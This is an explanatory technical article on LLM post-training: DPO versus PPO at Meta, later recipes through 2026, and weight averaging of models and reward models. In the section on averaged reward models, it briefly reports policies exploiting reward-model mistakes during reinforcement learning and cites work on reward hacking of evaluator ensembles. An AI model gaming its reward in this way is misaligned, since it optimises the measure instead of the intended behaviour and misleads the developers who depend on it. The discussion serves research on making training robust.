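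An NLL term seems to help much less with general instructions than it did with mathematics. Yuan and colleagues added one to DPO for a Llama 3 8B model and tried five weights from 0.01 to 0.5. The best, 0.03, raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 24.3% to 26.1% and left the uncorrected score at 21.9%. One likely reason is that a question about houseplants has many good answers, so probability lost by the chosen answer can easily go to another good one, while a mathematics problem has far more ways to go wrong.

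The term seems to protect against the worst failures. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that adding such a term prevented the collapse. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rate further, but the collapse returned when they kept much more than 15% of the pairs.

Im and colleagues objected that an NLL term always pushes the chosen answer's probability up, even when it hasn't fallen. They proposed penalizing any change in the two answers' combined, length-adjusted probability, so that probability lost by the rejected answer tends to go to the chosen one rather than to an answer outside the pair. With Llama 3.1 8B, they reported relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and more than 9% on general benchmarks.

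## Why Meta preferred DPO to PPO, and how the reasons have held up

The Llama Team gave four reasons for ending each round with DPO instead of PPO.

- DPO took less compute on large models.
- It gave better results, especially on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count.
- More complex reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable.
- They are also harder to scale.

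A member of the post-training team, whom Lambert quoted in Interconnects, also liked that separate groups could all feed data into one simple loop. The team member said the loop made results reproducible, which makes sense because DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. If a group changes its data and a benchmark score moves, the data are the likely cause. Under PPO, the policy generates new answers in every run, so two runs on the same prompts soon train on different text.

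Meta published no scores for its comparison of DPO and PPO, and didn't report the PPO model's size, which reward model it used or how much effort went into tuning it. Lambert thought that fairly new teams, still building their systems, had chosen DPO mostly for its simplicity, and he advised readers not to fixate on the choice. In his view, DPO scales more easily, but online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers during training, can ultimately achieve better results.

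### What PPO would have cost at 405 billion parameters

A rough calculation, not Meta's own, shows why compute mattered. In 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so one copy of the 405B model takes 810 gigabytes. PPO may hold four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model, which predicts the reward an unfinished answer will get. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, or just the policy if the developer computes and stores the reference probabilities in advance.

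Models in training take up much more memory than frozen ones. In a common setup, each trained parameter needs 16 bytes to store the weight, its gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and the optimizer's two running averages. PPO trains both the policy and the value model, while DPO trains only the policy.

| Method | Weights alone | With gradients and optimizer data |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, all four models with 405B parameters | 3,240 GB | 14,580 GB |
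| PPO, with 70B reward and value models | 1,900 GB | 8,550 GB |
| DPO | 1,620 GB | 7,290 GB |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | 810 GB | 6,480 GB |

With four full-size models, PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO, or 183 GPUs with 80 GB each instead of 92, before counting the memory for the text being processed. Meta had used up to 16,000 such GPUs for pre-training, so it could have provided the extra memory. It could also have used smaller reward and value models, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, which would have left PPO needing only about 17% more memory than DPO.

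The time spent generating text during training is harder to avoid. A model can process all the tokens of existing answers in parallel, but it writes new answers one token at a time, and for each token the hardware has to read all 810 GB of weights. On 16 H100 processors, each reading about 3.35 terabytes per second, this takes at least 15 milliseconds. An answer of 284 tokens, the average in Meta's comparison data, therefore takes at least 4.3 seconds. The processors can write many answers at once, but in a simple setup the update has to wait for the longest one.

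*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) also rates DPO as more efficient than PPO in compute, speed and engineering effort. Meta saved less than a comparison of the two methods alone suggests, because rejection sampling already required a reward model and a great deal of generated text. But DPO let Meta generate that text separately from training, with software built for fast generation, and reuse the results.

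Newer methods have also reduced the memory that online training needs. GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average reward in place of the value model's prediction. If a program can check the answers, GRPO doesn't need a reward model either. That leaves the policy and the reference model, the same two that DPO uses. The policy still has to generate answers during training, which is the main extra computation compared with DPO.

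### Whether DPO gives better answers

Three months before Meta released Llama 3.1, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) reached almost the opposite conclusion from Meta in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They compared the two methods on dialogue, safety and programming, using models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, and PPO did better in most of their tests.

They also identified a theoretical weakness in DPO. Suppose the reference model answers the question about vacation plant care with separate watering plans half the time and with the advice to soak every plant the other half. It never recommends putting the cactus in the refrigerator. The only preference pair favors the watering plans over the soaking advice. If the trained policy gives these two answers probabilities *a* and *b*, the DPO loss is

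$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever *b* is zero and *a* isn't. A policy that recommends the watering plans 10% of the time and the refrigerator 90% of the time therefore has zero loss. PPO can't produce this policy, because its penalty applies to whatever the policy generates, and the penalty for an answer that the reference model never gives is infinite. Xu and colleagues proved that every policy PPO can find with a reward model trained on the same pairs also minimizes the DPO loss, but that the reverse isn't true.

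Real language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, and training may not find the bad policy even though it gets a perfect DPO score. But the example shows that when DPO makes both answers in a pair less likely, the probability can move to answers outside the pairs. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the pairs from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such answers unlikely.

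PPO's advantage comes partly from training on the policy's own answers, so Xu and colleagues also tested iterative DPO, in which the current model writes new answers, a reward model or a set of program tests labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The latest model then becomes the reference model for the next iteration. This is the closest of their methods to Meta's, because Meta also collected new pairs each round.

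| Test | SFT model | DPO on existing pairs | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, reward score (7B) | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, share of safe answers (7B) | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness in the safety test (7B) | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems (34B) | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition programming problems (34B) | 3.9% | Not tested | 3.7% | 9.1% |
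| CodeContest programming problems (34B) | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

Fresh pairs helped most with dialogue. The models trained on HH-RLHF, and a reward model not used in training scored their answers. On this measure, iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. The improvement looked smaller when GPT-4 compared the answers directly. It preferred PPO to ordinary DPO in 42% of cases and ordinary DPO to PPO in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO still led iterative DPO by 36% to 28%.

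In the safety test, fresh pairs closed the gap in safety but not in helpfulness. The share of safe answers was 86.7% after one iteration and 99.7% after two, but helpfulness stayed well below PPO's even after four. The ordinary DPO model in the table was at an unusual disadvantage because Xu and colleagues had removed every pair in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe. When both answers were safe, the label showed which was more helpful, so the model could learn little about helpfulness from the remaining pairs. Keeping the pairs with two safe answers raised helpfulness to 2.46, above the PPO score in the table, but only 80.8% of answers were then safe. When PPO started from the same SFT model, it did better on both measures, scoring 4.47 for helpfulness with 99.6% of answers safe.

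DPO looks worst in the programming results. For the introductory and competition problems, which come from a dataset called APPS, PPO's reward was 10 when a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. Iterative DPO used the same tests to label five programs per problem as right or wrong. Even with these nearly perfect labels, iterative DPO made the SFT model slightly worse, whereas PPO more than doubled the SFT model's score on competition problems. PPO also helped larger models more. The 7B model did no better with PPO than with SFT alone, while the 34B model improved at every level of difficulty. If that trend continued, PPO should have been especially useful for a 405B model.

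But these experiments don't show how Meta's version of DPO would have performed. For the hardest problems, where none of the model's five programs passed, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer, so the model hadn't written it. They also used the standard DPO loss, without the NLL term that Meta added. On CodeContest, the ordinary DPO model wrote meaningless snippets and solved no problems. The NLL term might have limited this kind of damage, as it did in the mathematics experiments by Pang and colleagues.

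People judged Meta's pairs, which made them better suited to DPO than the pairs used for iterative DPO in the dialogue and safety tests, which a reward model labeled. Meta's pairs were less well suited in another way, because they came from the previous round's models, and a new round of SFT came between those models and the next DPO step. The pairs were therefore recent but not strictly on-policy, and the dialogue results suggest that training on such pairs captures only part of the benefit of online training.

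### How easily PPO can go wrong

Meta may also have got poor results from PPO because it is hard to tune. Xu and colleagues started with a basic version of PPO and added three improvements one at a time. The last column of the table shows the share of CodeContest problems solved by at least one of 1,000 programs.

| Version | Dialogue score | Introductory programming | CodeContest, 1,000 attempts |
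|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With normalized advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

An answer's advantage is how much better it scored than the value model predicted, and normalizing puts the advantages in each batch on a common scale. The moving reference model slowly follows the policy, so the penalty doesn't keep the policy too close to its starting point. Meta's rounds had a similar effect for DPO, since each new SFT checkpoint could serve as a new reference model.

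Basic PPO halved the model's score on introductory programming, so a team that tried only that version might reasonably have given up on PPO. This supports the Llama Team's view that PPO is less stable, but it also shows that comparing methods without tuning them can be misleading. DPO can be unstable too. Meta had to modify the DPO loss to make it work well, and standard DPO failed completely on CodeContest.

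Poor tuning might not explain the IFEval result, though, because even basic PPO scored higher than iterative DPO in the dialogue test. Meta's reward model may instead have been bad at checking precise instructions. If a user asks for fewer than 100 words and the reward model scores longer answers higher, PPO will train the policy to write too much. DPO would train it directly on an annotator's choice of the answer with the right length. Meta didn't report whether this happened, but it would reconcile Meta's results with those of Xu and colleagues, whose largest gains from PPO came when the reward came from program tests.

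Xu and colleagues also acknowledged that they hadn't studied how to train a robust reward model, which both PPO and iterative DPO need. They didn't use IFEval, and their largest model had less than a tenth as many parameters as Meta's. Their work shows that PPO can beat DPO, especially with a reliable reward, but not that Meta was wrong about its own models.

### Llama 3.3 and online preference optimization

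A later Meta model suggests the offline recipe left room for improvement. Meta released Llama 3.3, a 70B-only model, on December 6, 2024. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, credited the latest post-training techniques, "including online preference optimization", according to The Stack's *Meta’s new AI model is licensed to help train… your own LLMs*.

Online preference optimization compares answers generated by the model being trained, and it doesn't require PPO. A developer can sample several answers from the current model, use a reward model to pick the best and worst, and apply a DPO update to that pair before sampling again. Al-Dahle's statement doesn't show which method Meta used. Meta's model card mentions only SFT and reinforcement learning with human feedback, a term broad enough to cover either method.

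The card compares Llama 3.3 with all three Llama 3.1 models. These are the scores for Llama 3.3 and the two larger 3.1 models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Precise instructions | 87.5 | 92.1 | 88.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 68.0 | 77.0 | 73.8 |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 80.5 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| MBPP EvalPlus | Writing code | 86.0 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
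| MGSM | Mathematics in several languages | 86.9 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 48.0 | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| MMLU Pro | Harder questions on many subjects | 66.4 | 68.9 | 73.3 |
| MMLU | Questions on many subjects | 86.0 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| BFCL v2 | Calling tools | 77.5 | 77.3 | 81.1 |

IFEval was the one benchmark the Llama Team named when it explained its preference for DPO. Llama 3.3 failed 37% fewer of the benchmark's instructions than Llama 3.1 70B and outscored a model almost six times its size. DPO may have beaten Meta's version of PPO in early 2024, but it left the 70B model well short of its limit.

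Most of Llama 3.3's gain over Llama 3.1 70B probably came from post-training. Its model page lists Llama 3.1 70B as the base model, and the MMLU score, which depends heavily on knowledge from pre-training, didn't change. The largest gains were in instruction following, mathematics and code, where a program can check many of the answers. Al-Dahle named online preference optimization as one of several advances, but Meta hasn't published a separate test of it, so its contribution is unknown. Better training data could have produced a similar pattern of gains.

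### Llama 4: reinforcement learning in the middle

For the first Llama 4 models, released four months later on April 5, 2025, Meta changed the order of post-training to a light SFT stage, then online reinforcement learning, then a light DPO stage. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) explains that SFT and DPO can "over-constrain" a model, which limits exploration during reinforcement learning and lowers accuracy, especially in reasoning, coding and mathematics.

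Exploration matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model sometimes does. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem, and each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. Training needs a difference between the attempts to know which to encourage. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, all 16 get the same reward with probability

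$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$$

If the model solves a problem half the time, its 16 attempts almost never all succeed or all fail. If it solves the problem 99% of the time, or only 1% of the time, this happens in 85% of cases. Heavy SFT can have a similar effect by teaching the model to approach a problem the same way every time. If that approach is wrong, all 16 attempts fail and the model never finds a better one.

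Meta addressed both problems. It had Llama models judge the difficulty of its SFT data, removed more than half of the data as too easy and trained lightly on the rest. During reinforcement learning, it alternated between training the model and using it to select prompts of medium or high difficulty. Meta described the result as "a step change in performance". The final DPO stage handled what Meta called corner cases in answer quality. DPO had been the main optimization method in Llama 3.1, but in Llama 4 it only made corrections after reinforcement learning.

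For Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training at the time, Meta removed 95% of the SFT data. It also discarded prompts on which all answers did equally well. This suggests a method that compares several answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does, but Meta didn't name its algorithm. We therefore know that Meta went back to online reinforcement learning, but not whether it went back to PPO.

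Meta's problem with heavy SFT and DPO doesn't necessarily mean that using them in Llama 3.1 was a mistake, because Llama 3.1 had no reinforcement learning stage for them to interfere with. They might still have made rejection sampling less useful, since a model that writes 20 similar answers gives the reward model little to choose from. But the Llama Team didn't report how varied the answers were.

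The goals had changed as well. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, had shown how much reinforcement learning could improve a model's reasoning when programs check the answers. Llama 3.1's preference data, by contrast, came mostly from general English questions, and for most of those no program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

Llama 4 also shows how much the efficiency of online training depended on engineering. According to Meta, its existing training system kept all the models in the same memory. The new system put them on separate processors, divided the hardware among them according to their speed, and let each run without waiting for the others. Meta reported that training became about ten times more efficient than in previous generations. The Llama Team's objection that reinforcement learning was harder to scale therefore partly reflected the limits of Meta's software in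 2024.

This evidence all comes from Meta's account, which includes no experiment comparing the new order with the old one. The models also differed from Llama 3 in architecture and pre-training data, so we can't tell from their benchmark scores how much the change in post-training helped.

### What Meta has disclosed about Muse

Meta's 2026 models rely on reinforcement learning too, but Meta has disclosed much less about them. Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, came out on April 8, 2026, after what Meta called a ground-up overhaul of its AI work. In its account of training, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) goes from pre-training to reinforcement learning without mentioning SFT, DPO or PPO. DeepLearning.AI's article *Life After Llama* lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed.

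Meta still agreed with one of the Llama Team's concerns, writing that large-scale reinforcement learning is "notoriously prone to instability". It said that its new training system had overcome this and gave "smooth, predictable gains". As evidence, it published plots in which the model's success rate on training problems rose by about the same amount each time the number of training steps doubled.

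The plots show increases in both the success rate of a single attempt and the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Meta took this as a sign that the model had become more reliable without losing variety. If reinforcement learning had only made the model repeat the solutions it already preferred, the single-attempt rate would have risen while the 16-attempt rate stayed flat or fell. Accuracy also rose on problems that weren't in the training set.

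Meta's reward for Muse Spark combined correctness with a penalty for long reasoning. On some tests, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its reasoning again and improved further. DPO on stored pairs seems unlikely to produce this sequence, because the pairs would reflect how long an earlier model reasoned. With online training, the length of the answers can change from one update to the next.

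Later releases added few details about the recipe. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer, a 30B model from August 2026, from the larger Muse Spark, training it to reproduce that model's behavior. In the model card, copied in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta names SFT and reinforcement learning as its safety training methods. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the October announcement of a more capable series, credits advances in pre-training and reinforcement learning. It also reports that training on chosen tasks carried over better to unfamiliar ones when the base model was larger and stronger.

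Three days after Muse Wonder, Meta released an 816-billion-parameter model whose weights developers can download, as they could with Llama 3.1. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), mentions "additional safety post-training" but doesn't describe it, and contains nothing like the account of post-training that Meta published in July 2024. It is therefore unknown whether Meta still uses DPO.

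### DPO in the recipes of 2026

Other developers have published more, and most of the leading ones no longer list DPO. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how the stages of post-training changed from InstructGPT to June 2026. Finbarr Timbers worked with Lambert on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the Tülu and Olmo models.

| Model | Date | Main stages | DPO listed |
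|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO | Yes |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | SFT, reinforcement learning for reasoning, SFT on selected answers, more reinforcement learning | No |
| Olmo 3 | Late 2025 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Yes |
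| MiMo Flash v2 | January 2026 | SFT, about six specialist models, distillation into one | No |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use | No |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | More than ten specialist models, distillation into one | No |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | Three specialists, SFT on their answers, more reinforcement learning | No |
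| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | SFT, two rounds of distillation from more than ten specialists | No |

Several of these recipes use multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The developer first trains a specialist for each subject, usually with SFT and reinforcement learning. A general model then writes its own answer to a prompt, and the specialist in that subject acts as its teacher. Training brings the general model's probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's by minimizing

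$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where *y*_{<t} is the answer up to that token. A preference pair gives one judgment on two complete answers. A teacher gives feedback on every token, and it does so on text that the current model actually wrote.

The organizational reason for Llama 3's simple loop has held up better than the choice of DPO. Llama 3's groups contributed data to a common loop, while groups using the newer method contribute whole specialist models. Lambert and Timbers think this method spread partly because groups can train the specialists in parallel, and because mixing mathematics, code and agent tasks in one reinforcement learning run eventually makes some skills worse as others improve.

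However, models are harder to combine than data. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert quoted Nvidia's finding that teachers trained in very different ways couldn't simply be merged into one model. Nvidia had developed the teachers and the general model at the same time, and thought that different SFT data had led them to reason differently. The general model's answers were then unlike anything in a teacher's training, which made the teacher's feedback less reliable.

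Lambert and Timbers disagree somewhat about why DPO disappeared. Lambert suspects that it is most useful when the SFT data come from other developers' models, as they largely did for Olmo 3, because it can correct small flaws that such data leave in the model. A lab that trains on answers closer to its own model's would have less to gain. He still thinks DPO would work for many teams that are starting out and want improvements without using much compute.

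Timbers thinks fashion may also have contributed. He doubts that labs thoroughly tested the effect of removing preference training before they dropped it. He points out that Nvidia saw large gains from an ordinary stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback in Nemotron 3 Super, even though such stages had also become unpopular. Human preferences can still shape a model through the reward in reinforcement learning, so the decline of DPO doesn't mean that developers have stopped using comparisons like the ones Meta collected.

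## Averaging the weights of several training runs

The Llama 3.1 groups combined their data in one loop, and Meta also combined models within it. At the reward model, SFT and DPO stages, it averaged the weights of models trained with different versions of the data or different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). The usual practice is to keep only the best run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the averaging in a single sentence.

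If θ_*i* stands for all the parameters, or weights, of model *i*, the average of *k* models is

$$\bar\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i = 1$$

Here *s*_*i* is the share that model *i* gets, which is 1/*k* in a plain average. The Llama Team did not report the shares, how many models it averaged, or how the result compared with the best single run.

### Weights, predictions and checkpoints

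Averaging the weights of several models produces a single model of the usual size. An ensemble, the older way to combine models, runs all of them on the same input and averages their predictions, so five models with 405 billion parameters would need five times the memory and computation of one. A single model suited Meta's post-training loop because the reward model had to score 10 to 30 answers per prompt and DPO needed one SFT checkpoint to start from.

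Developers can also average checkpoints from one run. Each training update depends on a small sample of the data, so the weights fluctuate around good values, and averaging reduces the fluctuation. Meta produced the final pre-trained model by averaging checkpoints from the end of pre-training, while the learning rate fell to zero. Averaging checkpoints can also help in preference training. *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging* (2025) reports that in a run with SimPO, a relative of DPO, the best average scored 0.99% higher than the final checkpoint on tests of toxicity and truthfulness. But checkpoints from one run tend to share their mistakes, and in post-training Meta averaged separate runs, which differ more.

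### When two good models have a good average

A network with only two parameters, *a* and *b*, could multiply its input by *a* and then by *b*. If the correct output for an input of 1 is 4, any pair with *ab* = 4 produces it.

| Two training runs | Parameters (*a*, *b*) | Outputs | Average of the outputs | Output with averaged parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same start, small changes | (1.8, 2.1) and (2.2, 1.9) | 3.78 and 4.18 | 3.98 | 2.0 × 2.0 = 4.00 |
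| Same start, large changes | (1, 4) and (4, 1) | 4 and 4 | 4 | 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 |
| Different starts | (2, 2) and (−2, −2) | 4 and 4 | 4 | 0 × 0 = 0 |

In the first row, the two runs ended near the same solution and erred in opposite directions, so averaging removed the error. In the other rows, each run is perfect, but the average is bad. The points (1, 4) and (4, 1) lie on a curve of perfect solutions, but the straight line between them leaves that curve. The average lies on that line, so it works only if the loss stays low there. Researchers call this property linear mode connectivity and say that such models lie in the same basin.

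Large networks have a huge number of equivalent solutions, because swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change the output. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier experiment with image classifiers trained from scratch. Two networks began with the same random weights but saw the data in a different order, and averaging their weights produced a network that did no better than guessing. When the two shared part of their training before separating, averaging no longer reduced accuracy. Fine-tuned models share all of pre-training, so they often lie in one basin. Meta's runs also shared pre-training, since its reward models and SFT models started from a pre-trained checkpoint and its DPO models from an SFT checkpoint.

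A shared basin guarantees less than it might seem to. If the loss curves upward along the line between two models, then

$$L\!\left(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) \le \frac{L(\theta_1)+L(\theta_2)}{2}$$

The average is therefore at least as good as a typical member, but it may still be worse than the best one. To do better, the models need different errors. Suppose the basin is roughly a quadratic bowl, and that errors common to all runs add *B* to the loss while errors peculiar to each run add *V*. The average of *k* runs then has an expected excess loss of

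$$B + \frac{V}{k}$$

If *B* and *V* are both 1, a single run has an excess loss of 2 and an average of four runs has 1.25, but averaging more runs can't bring it below 1. If every version of the data contains the same bad advice about cacti, averaging won't remove it.

Wortsman and colleagues saw the benefit of different errors when they averaged pairs of models. Averaging helped more when fine-tuning had moved the two models' weights in more different directions, and they could increase this difference by varying the learning rate, the random seed or the way they altered the training images. This may be why Meta averaged runs with different data and hyperparameters. But a run can move so far that it leaves the basin, as in the second row of the table.

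### How much averaging has helped

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and their captions, 72 times with random hyperparameters. They tested the resulting models on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and on five related test sets with unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Average on the five other sets |
|---|---|---|
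| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Plain average of all 72 | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Average of 5 selected models | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The plain average was slightly worse than the best model on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging failed mainly when some runs had used high learning rates. To exclude such runs, they ranked the models by accuracy on held-out data, started with the best, and added each of the others only if the averaged model didn't get worse. This "greedy soup" performed close to the ensemble but took only as much compute to run as one model.

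The gains were smaller in other experiments. With a much larger image model, the greedy method combined 14 of 58 runs and reached 90.94%, compared with 90.72% for the best single run on the held-out data. On four text classification tasks with the older language models BERT and T5, the method gained between 0 and 0.8 points.

The closest public match to Meta's procedure is *Souper-Model* (2025), by Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues, also at Meta. They trained five 70B models with the Llama 3 architecture on variations of one data mix and tested them on ∞Bench, a benchmark of long documents. The models scored between 24.87% and 27.44%, with a mean of 26.70%. A plain average of their weights scored 27.44%, the same as the best of the five. Selecting models and tuning each one's share of the average raised this to 28.0%, but Maiti and colleagues tuned on the same test scores that they reported,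 so this further gain may be partly luck.

Plain averaging therefore did as well as picking the best run, without having to identify it. A larger comparison also suggests that averaging is most useful for avoiding a mediocre run. On a tool-use benchmark, about 500 separate checkpoints had a mean score of 49.85%, while about 100 random combinations of checkpoints had a mean score of 52.75%.

Averaging gave worse results for models with less in common. Maiti and colleagues took four 70B tool-use models from different developers, all derived from Llama 3. The best model scored 78.56%, while the plain average scored 68.33%. A combination of three, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, scored 80.68%. It included the weakest of the four, which scored 54.49% on its own, because the method selects models that are strong in particular categories of the benchmark.

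Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested an even more mixed collection in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, then combined random subsets using six methods. Only the simplest method, which adds up the changes each fine-tuning run made to the base model, gave reliable gains across 16 benchmarks, and these were generally below 1%.

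Meta's runs were probably much more alike than these public models, so plain averaging was less likely to do harm. But the evidence suggests only a small gain over Meta's best run at any one stage. Small gains could have added up, since Meta averaged at three stages in each of six rounds, but nobody has published a test of this.

### Averaged reward models

The evidence is stronger for reward models. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models to judge summaries, varying the order of the data, the hyperparameters and the SFT checkpoint each started from. They then averaged the models' weights. A policy trained by reinforcement learning against the averaged reward model beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons.

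In best-of-*N* selection, which is how Meta used its reward model, an average of six reward models also picked better summaries than a single one did. During reinforcement learning, the policy took longer to start exploiting the reward model's mistakes when more models were averaged, although ten gave no higher peak than six. A large language model supplied the preference labels and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement people would have noticed.

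Ramé and colleagues think that averaging weights weakens features learned by only some of the runs more than averaging predictions does. In a simplified network with two layers, a feature affects the score only if the first layer detects it and the second layer uses it. If a fraction *p* of the runs learn the feature, averaging the predictions reduces its strength to *p*, while averaging the weights reduces it by a factor of *p* in each layer, which multiplies to *p*².

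For example, suppose 90% of runs learn that a good summary mentions the main event, and 10% learn a quirk from some mislabeled pairs. Averaging the runs' predictions makes the useful feature count 9 times as much as the quirk (0.9 against 0.1), while averaging their weights makes it count 81 times as much (0.81 against 0.01). To test this, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels. The weight-averaged reward model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble and was more accurate on summaries from new models.

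The same formula suggests a drawback for Meta, because a rare feature can be valuable knowledge as well as a mistake. If the reward model learns that soaking is bad for cacti from only one of four data versions, averaging the weights could reduce that feature to a sixteenth of its strength, while averaging predictions would keep a quarter. Real networks are more complicated than this formula.

Reward models also have an output layer that pre-training doesn't provide. If each run started this layer from different random numbers, the runs would no longer have a fully shared start. Ramé and colleagues avoided this by training the layer on its own first. The Llama Team didn't say how it handled this.

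Averaging can't remove faults that every reward model shares. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier findings that ensembles hold up better under optimization when their members differ in pre-training than when they differ only in the random seed for fine-tuning, though even the more varied ensembles had some failures in common. Weight averaging depends on shared pre-training, so it can't easily benefit from differences in pre-training. For instance, it probably wouldn't remove the preference for words about individual achievement that Christian and colleagues found in Llama-based reward models.

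### Combining the work of separate groups

Suppose one group gets its best SFT results with extra code in the data mix, and another with extra dialogues in other languages. Meta can average the weights of the two finished models and adjust the balance by changing each model's share, with no further training. Otherwise it would have to choose one mix or train a new model on a compromise.

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) gives the most detailed account of such a process, for a model with 111 billion parameters. Cohere started from one instruction-following model and trained six experts in subjects such as code, mathematics and safety. It averaged them after SFT, trained six new experts from the result with preference data or reinforcement learning, and averaged again. Each team could choose its own data and hyperparameters. Cohere set each expert's share of the average by trial and error, and found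 that more complex merging methods brought no significant improvement.

Raising an expert's share of the average usually improved the merged model's performance in that expert's subject, but Cohere found it much harder to predict which other subjects would get worse. Sometimes one expert interfered with the others, even because of small differences in how they formatted their answers. Cohere therefore added a little data from other subjects to each expert's training, and concluded that keeping the experts consistent mattered more than making each as strong as possible. Averaging took little computation, but testing every candidate was a bottleneck because Cohere tracked about 500 measures.

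The finished Command A did worse than the code expert on some coding tests. It scored 79.5% on database queries, compared with the expert's 85.5%, and 55.7% on translating the old programming language COBOL into Python, compared with 64.6%. It scored higher than the expert on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, with 26.8% against 23.4%. Cohere trained the model further after the last merge, so averaging alone may not explain these differences.

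Averaging can also restore a skill that one run has damaged. Maiti and colleagues combined three 8B tool-use models that scored 28.5%, 67.8% and 56.0% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and gave 70% of the weight to the lowest-scoring one. The combined model scored 64.0%, whereas averaging the three scores in the same proportions would give 39%. It also beat all three models at using tools.

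Averaging weights can also combine models trained for different goals. *Rewarded soups* (2023) averaged policies trained separately on different rewards, and the result sometimes did better than a single policy trained on a mixture of those rewards. The paper suggests that averaging also makes performance more stable.

It isn't clear how much Meta used averaging this way. Its different "versions of data" could have been mixes from separate groups or small revisions of one mix. Meta also trained a code expert, but describes it as a source of annotations and sampled answers, not as a model it averaged into the assistant.

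Averaging also makes the recipe harder to reproduce. Meta published one learning rate for SFT, and one learning rate and β for DPO, but it averaged runs with different hyperparameters, so some runs may have used other values. A developer who follows the published settings trains one model and lacks the other runs that Meta averaged.

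## Training data for code and mathematics

Developers can check many answers in code and mathematics without human judgment, by running a program or comparing a result with the known one. Meta came to depend on such checks because its largest model didn't improve when trained on its own unchecked answers.

### The code expert

Meta trained a code expert to write better programs than its general model could. It branched off the main pre-training run and continued training the copy on 1 trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. For the last several thousand steps, it used sequences of up to 16,000 tokens drawn from whole code repositories, so that the expert could work across several files. Meta then post-trained the expert in the usual way, but with SFT and DPO data mainly about code. In later rounds, Meta used the expert to collect annotations for code and to generate the candidates for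 rejection sampling on coding prompts.

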